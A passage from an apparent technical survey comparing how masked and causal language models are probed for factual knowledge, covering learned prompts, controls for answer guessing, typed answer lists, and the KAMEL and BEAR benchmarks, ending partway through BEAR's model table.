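The comparison by size holds up better. With OptiPrompt, GPT-2 XL scores 3.1 points below BERT-large and slightly above RoBERTa-large, while GPT-2 medium scores 12.5 points below BERT-large and 9.0 below RoBERTa-large. The only earlier result that does not recur is the widening gap between RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 medium, which shrinks here from 17.9 points to 9.0.

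AutoPrompt, by contrast, raises BERT-large's score by almost 14 points but GPT-2 medium's by only 5, and GPT-2 XL scores slightly lower with it than with the manual prompts. This seems to be partly a failure of the search. GPT-2 XL scored 18.3% with the prompts that AutoPrompt had found for BERT-base, compared with 15.4% with those found for GPT-2 XL itself. So a low AutoPrompt score for a causal model is poor evidence that the model lacks the facts.

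### Whether a learned prompt recalls facts or learns answers

Petroni and colleagues treated a LAMA score as a lower bound on what a model knows, and each improved prompt seemed to raise that bound. Jiang and colleagues described their gains this way. The reasoning holds only if the prompt itself doesn't supply answers. A thousand birthplaces show which cities are common, which helps in guessing where John Donne was born, even though Dante's alone, Florence, reveals nothing about it.

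Zhong and colleagues first measured how many answers they could predict from the training facts alone, without a language model. Always giving the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3% on T-REx. A naive Bayes classifier, which also learns which words in a subject's name go with which answers, scored 24.6%. For example, it learned that organisations with "football" in their names tend to be members of FIFA. It also got 62% of manufacturers right, because products like the Chevrolet Impala carry the maker's name.

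They then checked whether learned prompts can exploit such patterns. They replaced all of BERT's parameters with random numbers and optimised prompts for the resulting network. A random network has stored no facts, so every correct answer must come from the training facts. Zhong and colleagues ran this control on four masked models, including ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses parameters across its layers. They used only the facts whose answers are single tokens for all of them:

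| | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual prompt, pretrained | 30.6 | 32.2 | 23.6 | 27.4 |
| AutoPrompt, pretrained | 44.6 | 44.5 | 38.6 | 33.2 |
| AutoPrompt, random parameters | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt, pretrained | 50.8 | 52.7 | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| OptiPrompt, random parameters | 19.9 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 16.9 |

OptiPrompt gets nearly 20% of the facts right even when the network has stored none of them. Almost all of these correct answers are the most common answer in the relation's training data, such as "Antarctica" for continents. For the languages people speak, it does a little better than always giving the most common answer, because it answers "English" for some people and "French" for others.

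Subtracting the random network's OptiPrompt score from BERT's may undercount the facts BERT knows, because BERT may also know some of the facts that the random network got right. For example, it could have stored that a particular island belongs to Antarctica. For BERT-base, the difference is 30.9 percentage points, almost exactly the score with manual prompts. This doesn't show that OptiPrompt recalled nothing new, because the manual prompts also benefit from lucky guesses.

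AutoPrompt's zeros on the random network are misleading in the other direction, because they underestimate how much a prompt can learn with a pretrained model. On the pretrained BERT, AutoPrompt found some prompts that give the same answer to nearly every question. In six relations, its prompt produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. One of them, "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [Y]", led BERT to answer "bishop" for every person in the test. Barring answers from the prompt evidently wasn't enough to prevent this, since "consecrated" suggests a bishop almost as strongly as the word "bishop" would, and a random network can't make that association.

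### Easy and hard facts

To separate recall from guessing more directly, Zhong and colleagues divided the T-REx facts in two. A fact is easy if at least one of three models trained on the training facts gets it right: the naive Bayes classifier, a fine-tuned BERT that started from random parameters, or a fine-tuned BERT in which only the input vectors had started out random. The remaining facts are hard. The table shows BERT-base's scores:

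| Prompt | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Best single prompt from Jiang and colleagues | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt gains 26.7 points over manual prompts on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its improvement probably comes from learned answers. OptiPrompt gains 34.1 points on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. Its gain on hard facts is the best evidence in this experiment that a learned prompt can bring out facts that a manual prompt misses.

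A good part of that gain comes from repairing bad templates. LAMA's template for citizenship is "[X] is [Y] citizen", and the expected answer is the name of a country. Given a Norwegian politician, BERT-base answered "Danish", which fits the grammar, whereas the expected "Norway" does not. OptiPrompt raises the score on the hard facts in this relation from 0% to 39.0%. The score rises from 1.4% to 53.0% for religion, where LAMA's template has a similar fault, and from 3.0% to 50.7% for continents, where the template doesn't indicate that the answer should be a continent. The learned prompts show BERT what kind of answer is expected, but BERT still has to supply the right one. These three relations contribute (39.0 + 51.6 + 47.7) / 41 ≈ 3.4 of the 8.7 points.

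Results on individual facts were mixed. Only OptiPrompt got BERT to answer that Francis Hagerup, a Norwegian prime minister, had worked in Oslo. The manual prompt gave London and AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen. But with both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, BERT placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

The two one-to-one relations, which link places and their capitals, provide a further check, because guessing common answers does not help there and all but three of their 935 facts are hard. The learned prompts lose their advantage on these relations. The manual prompts score 68.0%, compared with 58.0% for AutoPrompt and 60.7% for the best version of OptiPrompt. Zhong and colleagues suggest that few prompts work well for these relations and that the optimisation has trouble finding them.

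The split is approximate. A hard fact may follow a pattern that the three models missed, and BERT may have stored many of the easy facts.

### Tests with new or evenly distributed answers

Qin and Eisner tried a stricter division of the facts, in which no answer appears in both the training and test sets. They started from the prompts that Jiang and colleagues had mined from Wikipedia, then optimised the vectors and weight of each prompt. This added 4.1 points for BERT-base and 3.2 for BERT-large, compared with 12 to 17 points under the ordinary division.

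This supports the view that most of the ordinary gain comes from learning answers. However, the stricter test probably underestimates recall, because training raises the probability of answers that appear in the training facts and lowers the probability of all others, including every correct answer in this test. The optimised prompts still gain 3 or 4 points, which suggests that they also express the relation better.

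Xu and colleagues tested learned prompts on WIKI-UNI, where every answer in a relation is equally common. With BERT-large, OptiPrompt beat the manual prompts by 13.7 points on LAMA (52.4% to 38.7%) but by only 2.2 points on WIKI-UNI (24.8% to 22.6%), where AutoPrompt scored lower than the manual prompts. OptiPrompt's advantage on WIKI-UNI was still 2.2 points after they subtracted the prompt's bias. The models in these tests chose only among answers of the right type, so learned prompts had less room to improve the scores.

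P-tuning's high scores evidently don't depend on strongly favouring the most common answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that when they hid the subject, P-tuning's prompts favoured particular answers more strongly than manual prompts or AutoPrompt did. They then cut the two most common answers in each relation down to the frequency of the third and retrained the prompts. BERT-base's score fell only from 49.4% to 48.8%, and RoBERTa-base's from 44.8% to 42.5%. When they kept all the data and penalised uneven predictions during training, both scores rose slightly, to 50.4% and 46.8%. The prompts could still have learned links between names and answers, as the naive Bayes classifier did.

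### What the controls mean for the GPT-2 results

Liu and colleagues conclude that the best GPT model, MegatronLM, "recovers" 64% of world knowledge. The controls rule out that reading of its score, because some of the correct answers would have been available from the training facts alone. But learned answers can't account for the whole score. Easy facts make up 31% of T-REx. If the 29,000 facts contain a similar share, then even with a prompt that had learned the answer to every easy one, MegatronLM's correct answers to hard facts would still amount to about 33% of all the facts. The same rough calculation leaves about 24% for BERT-large, 23% for GPT-2 XL and 15% for GPT-2 medium.

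The fine-tuning scores also suggest that P-tuning draws on stored facts. Fine-tuning scored 9.5 points lower than P-tuning, even though it can adjust all of GPT-2 XL's 1.5 billion parameters to fit the training facts and so should learn answers at least as well. Liu and colleagues think that fine-tuning overwrites some of the model's stored facts, while P-tuning leaves them intact.

The gaps between models are more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because every model had the same training facts. If learned answers added the same amount to each score, the gaps would not change. The amounts were roughly equal in the random-parameter control, where all four masked models scored 17% to 20%. But Zhong and colleagues did not run the control on GPT-2, and the other tests of learned answers in this section also used only masked models. A prompt could still teach GPT-2 more or fewer answers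 than it teaches BERT.

P-tuning may also exaggerate how far GPT-2 XL caught up. With manual prompts, GPT-2 XL scored 22.8%, about the same as always giving the most common answer on T-REx. BERT-large, at 33.5%, was already giving many of the common answers and more often used the expected form. Training on known facts supplies both the common answers and the expected form, so a model that lacks them gains more. Some of the 10.5 points by which GPT-2 XL closed the gap may therefore reflect what it learned about the test rather than facts that the manual prompts had failed to bring out.

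The 8.1-point gap between BERT-large and GPT-2 medium is harder to attribute to prompt wording, since each model had prompts optimised for it and GPT-2's prompts ended with the blank. But the gap may still reflect training data, because GPT-2's training text, unlike BERT's, left out Wikipedia, and a learned prompt can't make a model recall a fact it never encountered.

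## How the set of permitted answers changes the score

Petroni and colleagues fixed both the wording of the questions and the list of possible answers. All six models ranked the same 21,000 or so tokens, and every correct answer was one of those tokens. In later experiments, BERT-base scored about nine points higher when it chose only among answers of the right type. Tests of causal models have moved to answers of any length, which masked models have no straightforward way to produce.

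### One vocabulary for all the models

A model with a larger vocabulary can rank more wrong tokens above the right one. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens and ELMo's about 800,000, so Petroni and colleagues limited the answers to tokens that all their models shared. This removed about 97% of ELMo's possible answers but only about 30% of BERT's. The shared vocabulary therefore helped ELMo more than BERT, and can't explain why BERT did better.

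LAMA includes only facts whose answers are single tokens. A word usually gets its own token in BERT's vocabulary only if it is common, so LAMA's answers are common words. *KAMEL* points out that the answers about places are often countries or large cities, but can rarely be small villages. Common answers are easier to guess, which raises all the models' scores. Because the answers are common, LAMA scores also can't show whether masked or causal models are better at recalling rare names.

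### Facts that a tokenizer rules out

Adding a model to the comparison can shrink the test, because the new model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may split an answer that the other models keep whole. The version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters splits "Togo" into "To" and "##go", while the lower-case version has "togo" as a single token. Wiland and colleagues checked 194 country names and found that the version with capitals split 32% of them, the lower-case version 27%, and RoBERTa 88%.

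They also counted how many LAMA facts an experimenter would have to discard for RoBERTa and for XLM-RoBERTa, its multilingual relative. The figures are percentages of the facts in each relation:

| Relation | RoBERTa-base | XLM-RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 80.2 | 74.5 |
| Capital of a place | 89.8 | 45.8 |
| Official language | 45.1 | 30.9 |
| Musical instrument | 100.0 | 58.7 |
| Average over all relations | 62.9 | 31.7 |

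Most of the facts a relation loses can share a single answer. "Antarctica" is the answer to 72% of the continent facts, so 80% of them can be lost only if the tokenizer splits that word. Discarding the Antarctica facts would make the relation much smaller but also far less skewed.

The figures for RoBERTa are hard to reconcile with other experiments. RoBERTa uses the same vocabulary as GPT-2, and Liu and colleagues found roughly 29,000 T-REx facts whose answers were single tokens for both GPT-2 and BERT. That implies a loss of at most about 15%, compared with 63% in the table. Wiland and colleagues probably counted the tokens in each name without a space before it. Most whole words in GPT-2's vocabulary include the preceding space, so "guitar" on its own may need several tokens even if it needs only one in the middle of a sentence. This would explain the 100% loss for musical instruments,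 since it is hard to believe that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens doesn't contain a single instrument name.

*KAMEL* seems to have the same problem. It reports that LAMA's answers average 2.87 GPT-2 tokens. If 85% of the answers are one token long, the rest would need to average more than 13 tokens.

An experimenter who looks up RoBERTa's probability for "guitar" without the preceding space reads the wrong vocabulary entry, and the model is marked wrong even if it has stored the fact. This mismatch could explain some of RoBERTa's very low scores, such as the 1.2% that Qin and Eisner reported for RoBERTa-base.

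### The 18,000-word comparison

*CoLAKE* added RoBERTa to the comparison and dropped the causal models, which left a shared vocabulary of about 18,000 tokens. The table shows its results alongside those from 2019, all for models that are now long out of date.

| | T-REx, 2019 | T-REx, *CoLAKE* | Google-RE, 2019 | Google-RE, *CoLAKE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 4.7 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| ELMo 5.5B | 7.1 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
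| BERT-base | 31.1 | 32.5 | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | – | 24.7 | – | 5.3 |

BERT-base's scores rose slightly, as one would expect from a shorter list. Removing wrong answers from the 21,000 tokens can move the correct answer into first place, but it can't displace a correct answer that already ranks first.

ELMo's fall on T-REx therefore needs another explanation. *CoLAKE*'s list must overlap heavily with the original, though it isn't strictly a subset because it comes from a different group of models. Using the shorter list also removes facts whose answers aren't on it, but this could explain the fall only if nearly every T-REx fact that ELMo had got right was removed. That seems unlikely, because BERT-base's score went up and ELMo's Google-RE scores hardly moved. An error in running ELMo on the T-REx statements is more plausible, though *CoLAKE* gives no reason for the low score.

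*CoLAKE* gives the same scores for both versions of ELMo that *K-Adapter* had already published, and it also reprints the result *K-Adapter* reported for its own model. Both papers most likely contain a single set of ELMo measurements, so their agreement does little to confirm the scores. The 0.2% and 0.3% are best left out of any argument about masked training.

RoBERTa's deficit is better supported. In *K-Adapter*'s test of the large models, RoBERTa scored 27.1% on T-REx and BERT scored 33.9%. Both papers suggest the cause may be RoBERTa's vocabulary, which builds words from bytes instead of characters, and *K-Adapter* suggests it may break up some proper nouns. But every correct answer in these tests is a single token for all the models, so only the subject's name can be broken up. Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, found that BERT's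 accuracy stayed about the same however many tokens the subject's name was split into. They didn't test RoBERTa, but their result makes broken-up names a less likely cause.

The training text is another possible explanation. RoBERTa-large's first three completions of "Ravens can ___" were "win", "play" and "score", and "fly" was seventh. The first three presumably refer to the Baltimore Ravens, an American football team, which web pages mention more often than an encyclopedia does.

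*K-Adapter* limited the permitted answers to a vocabulary shared with RoBERTa, which hardly changed the gap between masked and causal models. BERT-large led Transformer-XL by 14.4 points on T-REx, compared with 14.0 in the original 2019 LAMA test.

### Ranking only answers of the right type

A list of common words contains many that are the wrong kind of answer. Petroni and colleagues print BERT-large's five most probable completions of "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___":

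| Word | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Manila | −3.2 | 4.1% |
| Philippines | −3.6 | 2.7% |
| February | −3.7 | 2.5% |
| December | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| Argentina | −4.0 | 1.8% |

The relation is country of origin, so the expected answer is "Philippines", and the fact counts as wrong because BERT-large ranks another word first. But "created in" can introduce a city, a country or a month, and BERT-large divides its probability among all three. If it ranks only countries, "Philippines" comes first and the fact counts as right.

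The English bulldog is a similar case. BERT-large ranked "dogs" first, "breeds" second and the expected answer, "dog", third. A list taken from the relation's own answers would probably include "dog" but neither plural, so "dog" would rank first. In both cases, changing the list changes the ranking but not the model's probabilities.

Restricting answers to the right type doesn't correct every error. BERT-large's first five answers for the language Carl III, a king of Sweden, communicated in were German, Latin, French, English and Spanish. These are all languages, so the restriction leaves German first. The restriction can also replace one wrong answer with another. RoBERTa-large's first five answers for the country of Sunshine Coast, British Columbia, were Florida, California, Texas, Hawaii and Mexico. Restricting the list to countries removes the four American states and leaves Mexico first.

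In *Multilingual LAMA*, Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) let the model choose only among the objects that occur in each relation's facts, a method they call typed querying. They applied it to mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, using LAMA facts and templates translated into 53 languages.

Typed querying also makes answers of several tokens manageable. "Hamburg" is one token for mBERT, but the French "Hambourg" is two, "Ham" and "##bourg". Kassner and colleagues give the model as many blanks as the name has tokens and average the log-probabilities. For a name e with l tokens, the score is

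score(e) = (1/l) × Σᵢ log p(blank i = eᵢ | statement with l blanks)

Averaging the log probabilities of a name's tokens keeps long names from scoring low simply because they have more negative numbers to add up. The model predicts each blank without seeing what goes in the others, so with open answers it can combine pieces of different names. Restricting the answers to a list of complete names prevents this. For answers of several tokens, the mean P@1 over the 53 languages was 17% with typed querying and 3% without it.

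English BERT-base gained as well. The next table compares its typed scores with open ones from earlier experiments:

| BERT-base, P@1 | Open answers | Answers of the right type |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx and Google-RE | 29.2 | 38.5 |
| T-REx and Google-RE, LAMA-UHN | 20.2 | 29.0 |
| T-REx | 31.1 | 39.6 |

The gains are between 8.5 and 9.3 points. They are approximate because the typed scores in the first two rows come from 37,498 facts instead of about 39,600. Xu and colleagues also restricted answers by type and got 37.1% on T-REx, which suggests a gain of 6 points.

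Kassner and colleagues argue that typed scores measure knowledge better than open ones, which also depend on grammar and on whether the model predicts the right kind of answer. For "[X] was born in ___", English BERT predicted cities, but mBERT predicted years. In French, the word for "in" depends on the country ("à Chypre", "au Mexique", "en Inde"), so no single template suits every answer.

Better templates helped mBERT only a little. Native speakers corrected the German, Hindi and Japanese templates and paraphrased some to elicit answers of the right type. The open scores rose from 18.1% to 20.9% in German, from 5.4% to 6.2% in Hindi and from 0.4% to 0.7% in Japanese. Kassner and colleagues conclude that rewriting templates doesn't solve the problem. But the trial was small, with 18 paraphrased templates in German, five in Japanese and one in Hindi, and in English a new template for religion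 had raised that relation's score by 60 points.

A drawback of typed querying is that the list of permitted answers gives the model information. The list is made up of the correct answers in the test, and it averages 151 names in the version that Dufter and colleagues used. A model that would never have produced a rare answer on its own gets it as an option, with the right spelling and form.

The list doesn't stop a model from guessing either. When asked which country something was created in, mBERT's most common answer was Japan in English, Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch, although the facts were the same. Taking the answer that most languages agreed on raised mBERT's score from 35.0% in English alone to 41.1%, which is above English BERT's 38.5%. The language of the question had evidently kept mBERT from giving some answers it could give in other languages.

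Typed querying should help causal models more than masked ones. A causal model doesn't see the full stop after the blank, so it may continue "Dante was born in" with "northern", beginning "northern Italy". Restricting the answers to a list of cities rules out such words and so removes part of BERT's advantage. However, Kassner and colleagues tested only masked models, and Llama 2 7B, the causal model in Xu and colleagues' typed tests, is far larger than BERT-large, so neither study isolates this effect.

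Among masked models, the list of permitted answers seems to affect the gaps between scores. RoBERTa-large trailed BERT-large by 6.8 points with *K-Adapter*'s open vocabulary, but by 4.9 in the typed test of Elazar and colleagues and by 2.3 in that of Xu and colleagues. These experiments also differ in other ways, including the relations they cover. Still, the pattern suggests that some of RoBERTa's wrong answers in open tests are of the wrong type, and that the gap in stored facts between the two models is smaller than the open scores imply.

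### A baseline that ignores the relation

Answering a cloze statement takes two steps, which Dufter and colleagues call typing and ranking. For "Paris is the capital of ___", typing means recognising that the answer is a country, and ranking means choosing France from the countries. A typed list, which here would contain only countries, does the first step for the model. To find out how hard ranking is, Dufter and colleagues tested fastText, a much simpler program that learns one fixed vector for each token from the words that tend to occur near it.

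Their method takes the vector for the subject and picks the permitted answer whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. If a name has several tokens, it averages their vectors. It uses no template, so the list of answers is its only information about the relation. If the lists for birthplace and place of death contained the same cities, it would always give a person the same city for both.

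They trained fastText on Wikipedia with vocabularies of different sizes. The scores are P@1 with typed answers:

| | Vocabulary | T-REx | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency baseline | – | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| BERT-base | 30,000 | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| fastText with BERT's tokens | 30,000 | 26.9 | 16.8 |
| fastText | 120,000 | 34.3 | 25.0 |
| fastText | 500,000 | 39.9 | 31.8 |
| fastText | 1,000,000 | 41.2 | 33.4 |

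With a vocabulary of a million tokens, fastText beats BERT-base by 1.6 percentage points on all facts and by 2.7 on facts where the subject's name doesn't hint at the answer. Guessing common answers doesn't explain this lead, because it grew when Dufter and colleagues removed the facts with each relation's most common answer. BERT-base fell to 35.7% and fastText rose to 42.5%. BERT-base also used fewer of the permitted answers, an average of 85 out of 151, compared with 119 for fastText.

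Dufter and colleagues conclude that BERT may answer cloze statements in much the same way, by finding the name of the right type most closely associated with the subject. Petroni and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2019. fastText gets about 40% of the facts right from such associations alone, so a typed score at that level is weak evidence that a model has stored the relation between subject and object.

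BERT may still have stored more knowledge than fastText. FastText needs a vocabulary of around half a million tokens to match BERT, and with BERT's own vocabulary it scores 12.7 points lower. The larger vocabulary gives many names their own vector, while BERT has to build most names from several tokens. When the subject had several tokens, fastText's accuracy fell but BERT's didn't. BERT can also infer the type of the answer from the template. FastText can't, so in the original LAMA test, which doesn't supply a list of answers of the right type, it would have no basis for choosing between a country and a language.

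The baseline doesn't include a causal language model, but it gives reason for caution about any comparison that restricts answers to one type. One model could improve relative to another because it associates names more strongly, even if it is no better at distinguishing a birthplace from a place of death.

### Answers of any length

*KAMEL*, from 2022, does without both the single token and the list. Kalo and Fichtel, who built it, wanted a test for causal models that covers more of what a knowledge base holds:

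| | LAMA (T-REx) | *KAMEL* |
|---|---|---|
| Relations | 41 | 234 |
| Test questions | 31,479 | 46,800 |
| Average answer length in GPT-2 tokens | 2.87 | 4.86 |
| Accepted names per answer | 1 | 3.19 |
| Questions with several answers | 1,035 | 4,296 |
| Numbers as answers | No | Yes |

*KAMEL* treats LAMA facts with the same subject and relation as one question with several answers, so there are fewer questions than facts. It also accepts other forms of a country's name, so a model can answer "USA" or "United States of America". The test leaves out questions whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as which sport the "Kenya national rugby league team" plays.

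A causal model can keep writing indefinitely, so the prompt needs to show it the answer format and where to stop. Kalo and Fichtel put up to ten solved questions from the same relation before each test question, with semicolons between answers and a percent sign at the end of each answer list. The model then writes its answer in the same format.

The score has to reflect both missing and superfluous answers. Suppose that a model gives English, Spanish, French and Italian as the languages Natalie Portman speaks, and that the expected answers are English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. Three of its four answers are right, so its precision is 75%. It found three of the five expected answers, so its recall is 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

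F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 67%

For a question with one answer and one response, F1 is simply 1 or 0, like P@1.

Kalo and Fichtel tested five causal models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, all now superseded. The largest, OPT-13B, did best. Its F1 scores were:

| Solved examples | LAMA | *KAMEL*, the same 40 relations | *KAMEL*, all relations |
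|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8 | 16.2 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 50.2 | 22.2 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 52.9 | 24.0 | 17.6 |

With ten examples, the model scores 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on *KAMEL*, a difference of 35.3 points. *KAMEL*'s additional relations account for only 6.4 of those points. The other 28.9 are the gap between the two tests on the relations they share, with the same model and scoring method.

Longer answers are one likely reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect because several other things change too. *KAMEL* samples its facts from the whole of Wikipedia instead of only the opening sections, so many of its subjects are obscure. The correct answer may be a small municipality, which LAMA's vocabulary would have excluded. Guessing common answers also helps less, since always giving the most common one in the training facts scores 9.7% on *KAMEL*. However, accepting other names for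 the same answer raises OPT-13B's score by about 1.5 points.

Even with open answers, the relations with the highest scores can have skewed answers. OPT-13B scored 93.0% on animal breeds, because most of the animals are racehorses and the answer is "Thoroughbred", and 91.6% on continents, where many of the answers are again "Antarctica". At the other extreme, it scored 0% on dates of birth and death, although it nearly always gave a plausible year. Its birth years were wrong by 59 years on average, and its years of death by 84.

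Kalo and Fichtel note that 52.9% on LAMA exceeds every published score for learned prompts. It is also 20 points above BERT-large's score from 2019. But BERT-large got that score without solved examples, and Adolphs and colleagues found that it reached 42.1% on T-REx when given ten random ones. That reduces the lead to about 11 points. The leading model has nearly forty times as many parameters as BERT-large, but it had to write out an answer, while BERT only had to rank tokens. The comparison does not show how a causal model of BERT-large's size would have done.

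### Short answers in current tests

Developers now mostly measure factual knowledge with short questions that a model answers in its own words, as in SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of SimpleQA's questions released in 2025. There is no list of permitted answers, and another language model judges whether the response means the same as the reference answer. This judge can accept "dogs" for "dog" and "the Philippines" for "Philippines", which removes most of the near misses that lowered BERT-large's score on LAMA. A model answering in its own words can also decline to answer, which is impossible in a test that always takes the first-ranked token.

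Some newer tests are stricter than LAMA. Calderon and colleagues require four correct answers for each fact, so a model is much less likely to get credit for a lucky guess.

This format suits models that generate text from left to right and stop when the answer is complete. A masked model fills a fixed number of blanks, which must be chosen in advance. Giving it three blanks for "Buenos Aires" would reveal the answer's length, while trying every length would again require a way to compare short names with long ones. Masked models such as BERT would also need fine-tuning to answer questions, but they don't need it to complete LAMA's cloze statements.

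A short answer also reveals less than a ranking. BERT-large ranked "Manila" first and "Philippines" a close second, which showed that it associated the programme with the right country. A written answer of "Manila" would have hidden this. Scoring complete sentences, as Wiland and colleagues do in BEAR, keeps the ranking, allows names of any length and works for both masked and causal models.

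## BEAR: scoring whole sentences so that both kinds of model can be compared

BEAR, a benchmark that Wiland and colleagues published in 2024, turns each fact into a multiple-choice question. The experimenter fills a template with each candidate answer in turn, has the model score each complete sentence, and counts the highest-scoring sentence as the model's answer. BEAR can test both masked and causal models because both can score whole sentences.

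The large gap between masked and causal models found in 2019 almost disappears on BEAR. BERT-large led GPT-2 medium by 13.2 points with LAMA's templates and by 8.1 with learned prompts, but it leads by only 0.9 on BEAR. Masked models still do slightly better than causal models of the same size, and Wiland and colleagues suggest that masked training may capture facts more effectively. Differences in training text could easily account for such a small lead. Masked models may also benefit from their sentence score, which is calculated differently from the one for causal models.

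### Ranking complete sentences

Wiland and colleagues illustrate the method with four candidates for the capital of Uganda. The score is a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. Each value in the last column is e raised to the candidate's score, divided by the sum of these powers for all four candidates.

| Sentence | Log-likelihood | Share |
|---|---|---|
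| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 | 65% |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 | 26% |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 | 7% |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 | 2% |

Kampala ranks first, so the fact counts as correct. The BEAR score is the percentage of facts a model gets right, averaged over three templates.

For a causal model, the log-likelihood of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

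log p(sentence) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Scoring whole sentences lets a causal model use words that come after the blank. In LAMA, it had to complete "Barack Obama is a" without the words "by profession". With sentence scoring, the experimenter fills in "politician" or "Democrat", and the model's probability for "by profession" counts towards the total. That probability should be lower after "Democrat", because few writers would follow it with "by profession".

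Kassner and colleagues averaged the scores of a name's tokens to avoid penalising long names, but Wiland and colleagues found that averaging token scores over the sentence generally gave worse results than adding them up. The later tokens of a long word are often almost certain once the model has the earlier ones, so they raise the average without making the word any more likely.

### A score for masked models

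Masked training doesn't give a model a probability for a whole sentence. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, used a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood to choose among the outputs of speech recognition and translation systems. It hides the tokens one at a time, records the log-probability of restoring each, and adds up the results:

PLL(sentence) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | all the other tokens)

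This formula gives inflated scores to words that the tokenizer splits. The cased version of BERT, for example, splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", and each piece is easy to predict when the other two are visible. The word therefore gets a high score even where it is a surprising choice.

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, corrected this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. The score for "souvenir" becomes

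log p(so | other words) + log p(##uven | so, other words) + log p(##ir | so, ##uven, other words)

The model now has to predict the pieces of each word from left to right, although it can still use all the other words in the sentence. On a set of simple sentences, the correction brought BERT's scores much closer to GPT-2's. BEAR uses the corrected version, but Wiland and colleagues found that the correction raised scores only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

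Masked scoring is slow because the model must process the sentence once for every token. BERT-base took about four times as long as GPT-2 to complete the test, although the two are roughly the same size.

### The facts in BEAR

Wiland and colleagues started with the 234 relations in *KAMEL* and dropped those whose facts change over time, such as where a person lives, because these favour models trained at the right time. They also dropped relations for which Wikidata often lists only some of the correct answers, such as the materials an object is made of. This left 78 relations with 40,916 facts. The standard version of BEAR, which takes much less time to run, has 60 relations and 7,731 facts.

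In 14 of the 60 relations, each answer belongs to exactly one subject, and the model chooses among 60 candidates. The other 46 relations have 5 to 25 candidates, about 23 on average, and every answer within a relation is correct equally often. Random guessing scores 4.7%, and always giving the same answer does no better.

Wiland and colleagues left out subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for a question about the manufacturer. They also required every subject and answer in the standard version to have a Wikipedia page with at least 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, to avoid obscure entries like the Antarctic islands in T-REx.

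The BEAR paper also reports a manual check of 100 random facts from the larger version of BEAR and 100 from T-REx. About 11% of the BEAR facts had several correct answers among the candidates, compared with 35% of the T-REx facts. Part of this difference arises because the T-REx check counted any correct answer in BERT's vocabulary, which is much larger than a list of a few dozen names and so more likely to contain a second correct answer. LAMA also removes the other correct answers it has on record before ranking, so the effect on its scores is smaller than 35% suggests.

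Some ambiguous facts remain in BEAR. For the country that Ronaldo represents, the correct answer is listed as Brazil, because the Wikidata entry is for the Brazilian striker. Llama 2 13B's answer was Portugal, the country of Cristiano Ronaldo, and it was marked wrong.

Using three templates per relation makes the score depend less on any single wording, but wording still matters. BERT-base got 63% of the facts right with "[X] is the capital of [Y]" and 65% with "[X] serves as the capital of [Y]", but only 20% with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". A few countries have their government outside the capital, but not nearly enough to explain the drop. The Llama 2 models showed no such drop.

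### The 22 models by size

The table lists the models in order of size, with scores in per cent. Much stronger models have replaced all of them. OPT is a family of causal models that Meta released in 2022.

| Model | Kind | Parameters | All facts | One-to-one relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Masked | 109 million | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | Masked | 125 million | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| OPT-125M | Causal | 125 million | 16.4 | 14.0 |
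| GPT-2 | Causal | 137 million | 13.5 | 9.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | Masked | 279 million | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| BERT-large | Masked | 335 million | 19.9 | 16.6 |
| OPT-350M | Causal | 350 million | 19.6 | 18.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 355 million | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | Causal | 355 million | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | Masked | 561 million | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 large | Causal | 812 million | 22.2 | 20.1 |
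| OPT-1.3B | Causal | 1.3 billion | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | Causal | 1.6 billion | 26.2 | 24.1 |
| Gemma 2B | Causal | 2 billion | 51.5 | 53.1 |
| OPT-2.7B | Causal | 2.7 billion | 37.3 | 35.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | Causal | 6.7 billion | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Causal | 7 billion | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Causal | 7 billion | 63.7 | 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Causal | 7 billion | 65.4 | 64.5 |
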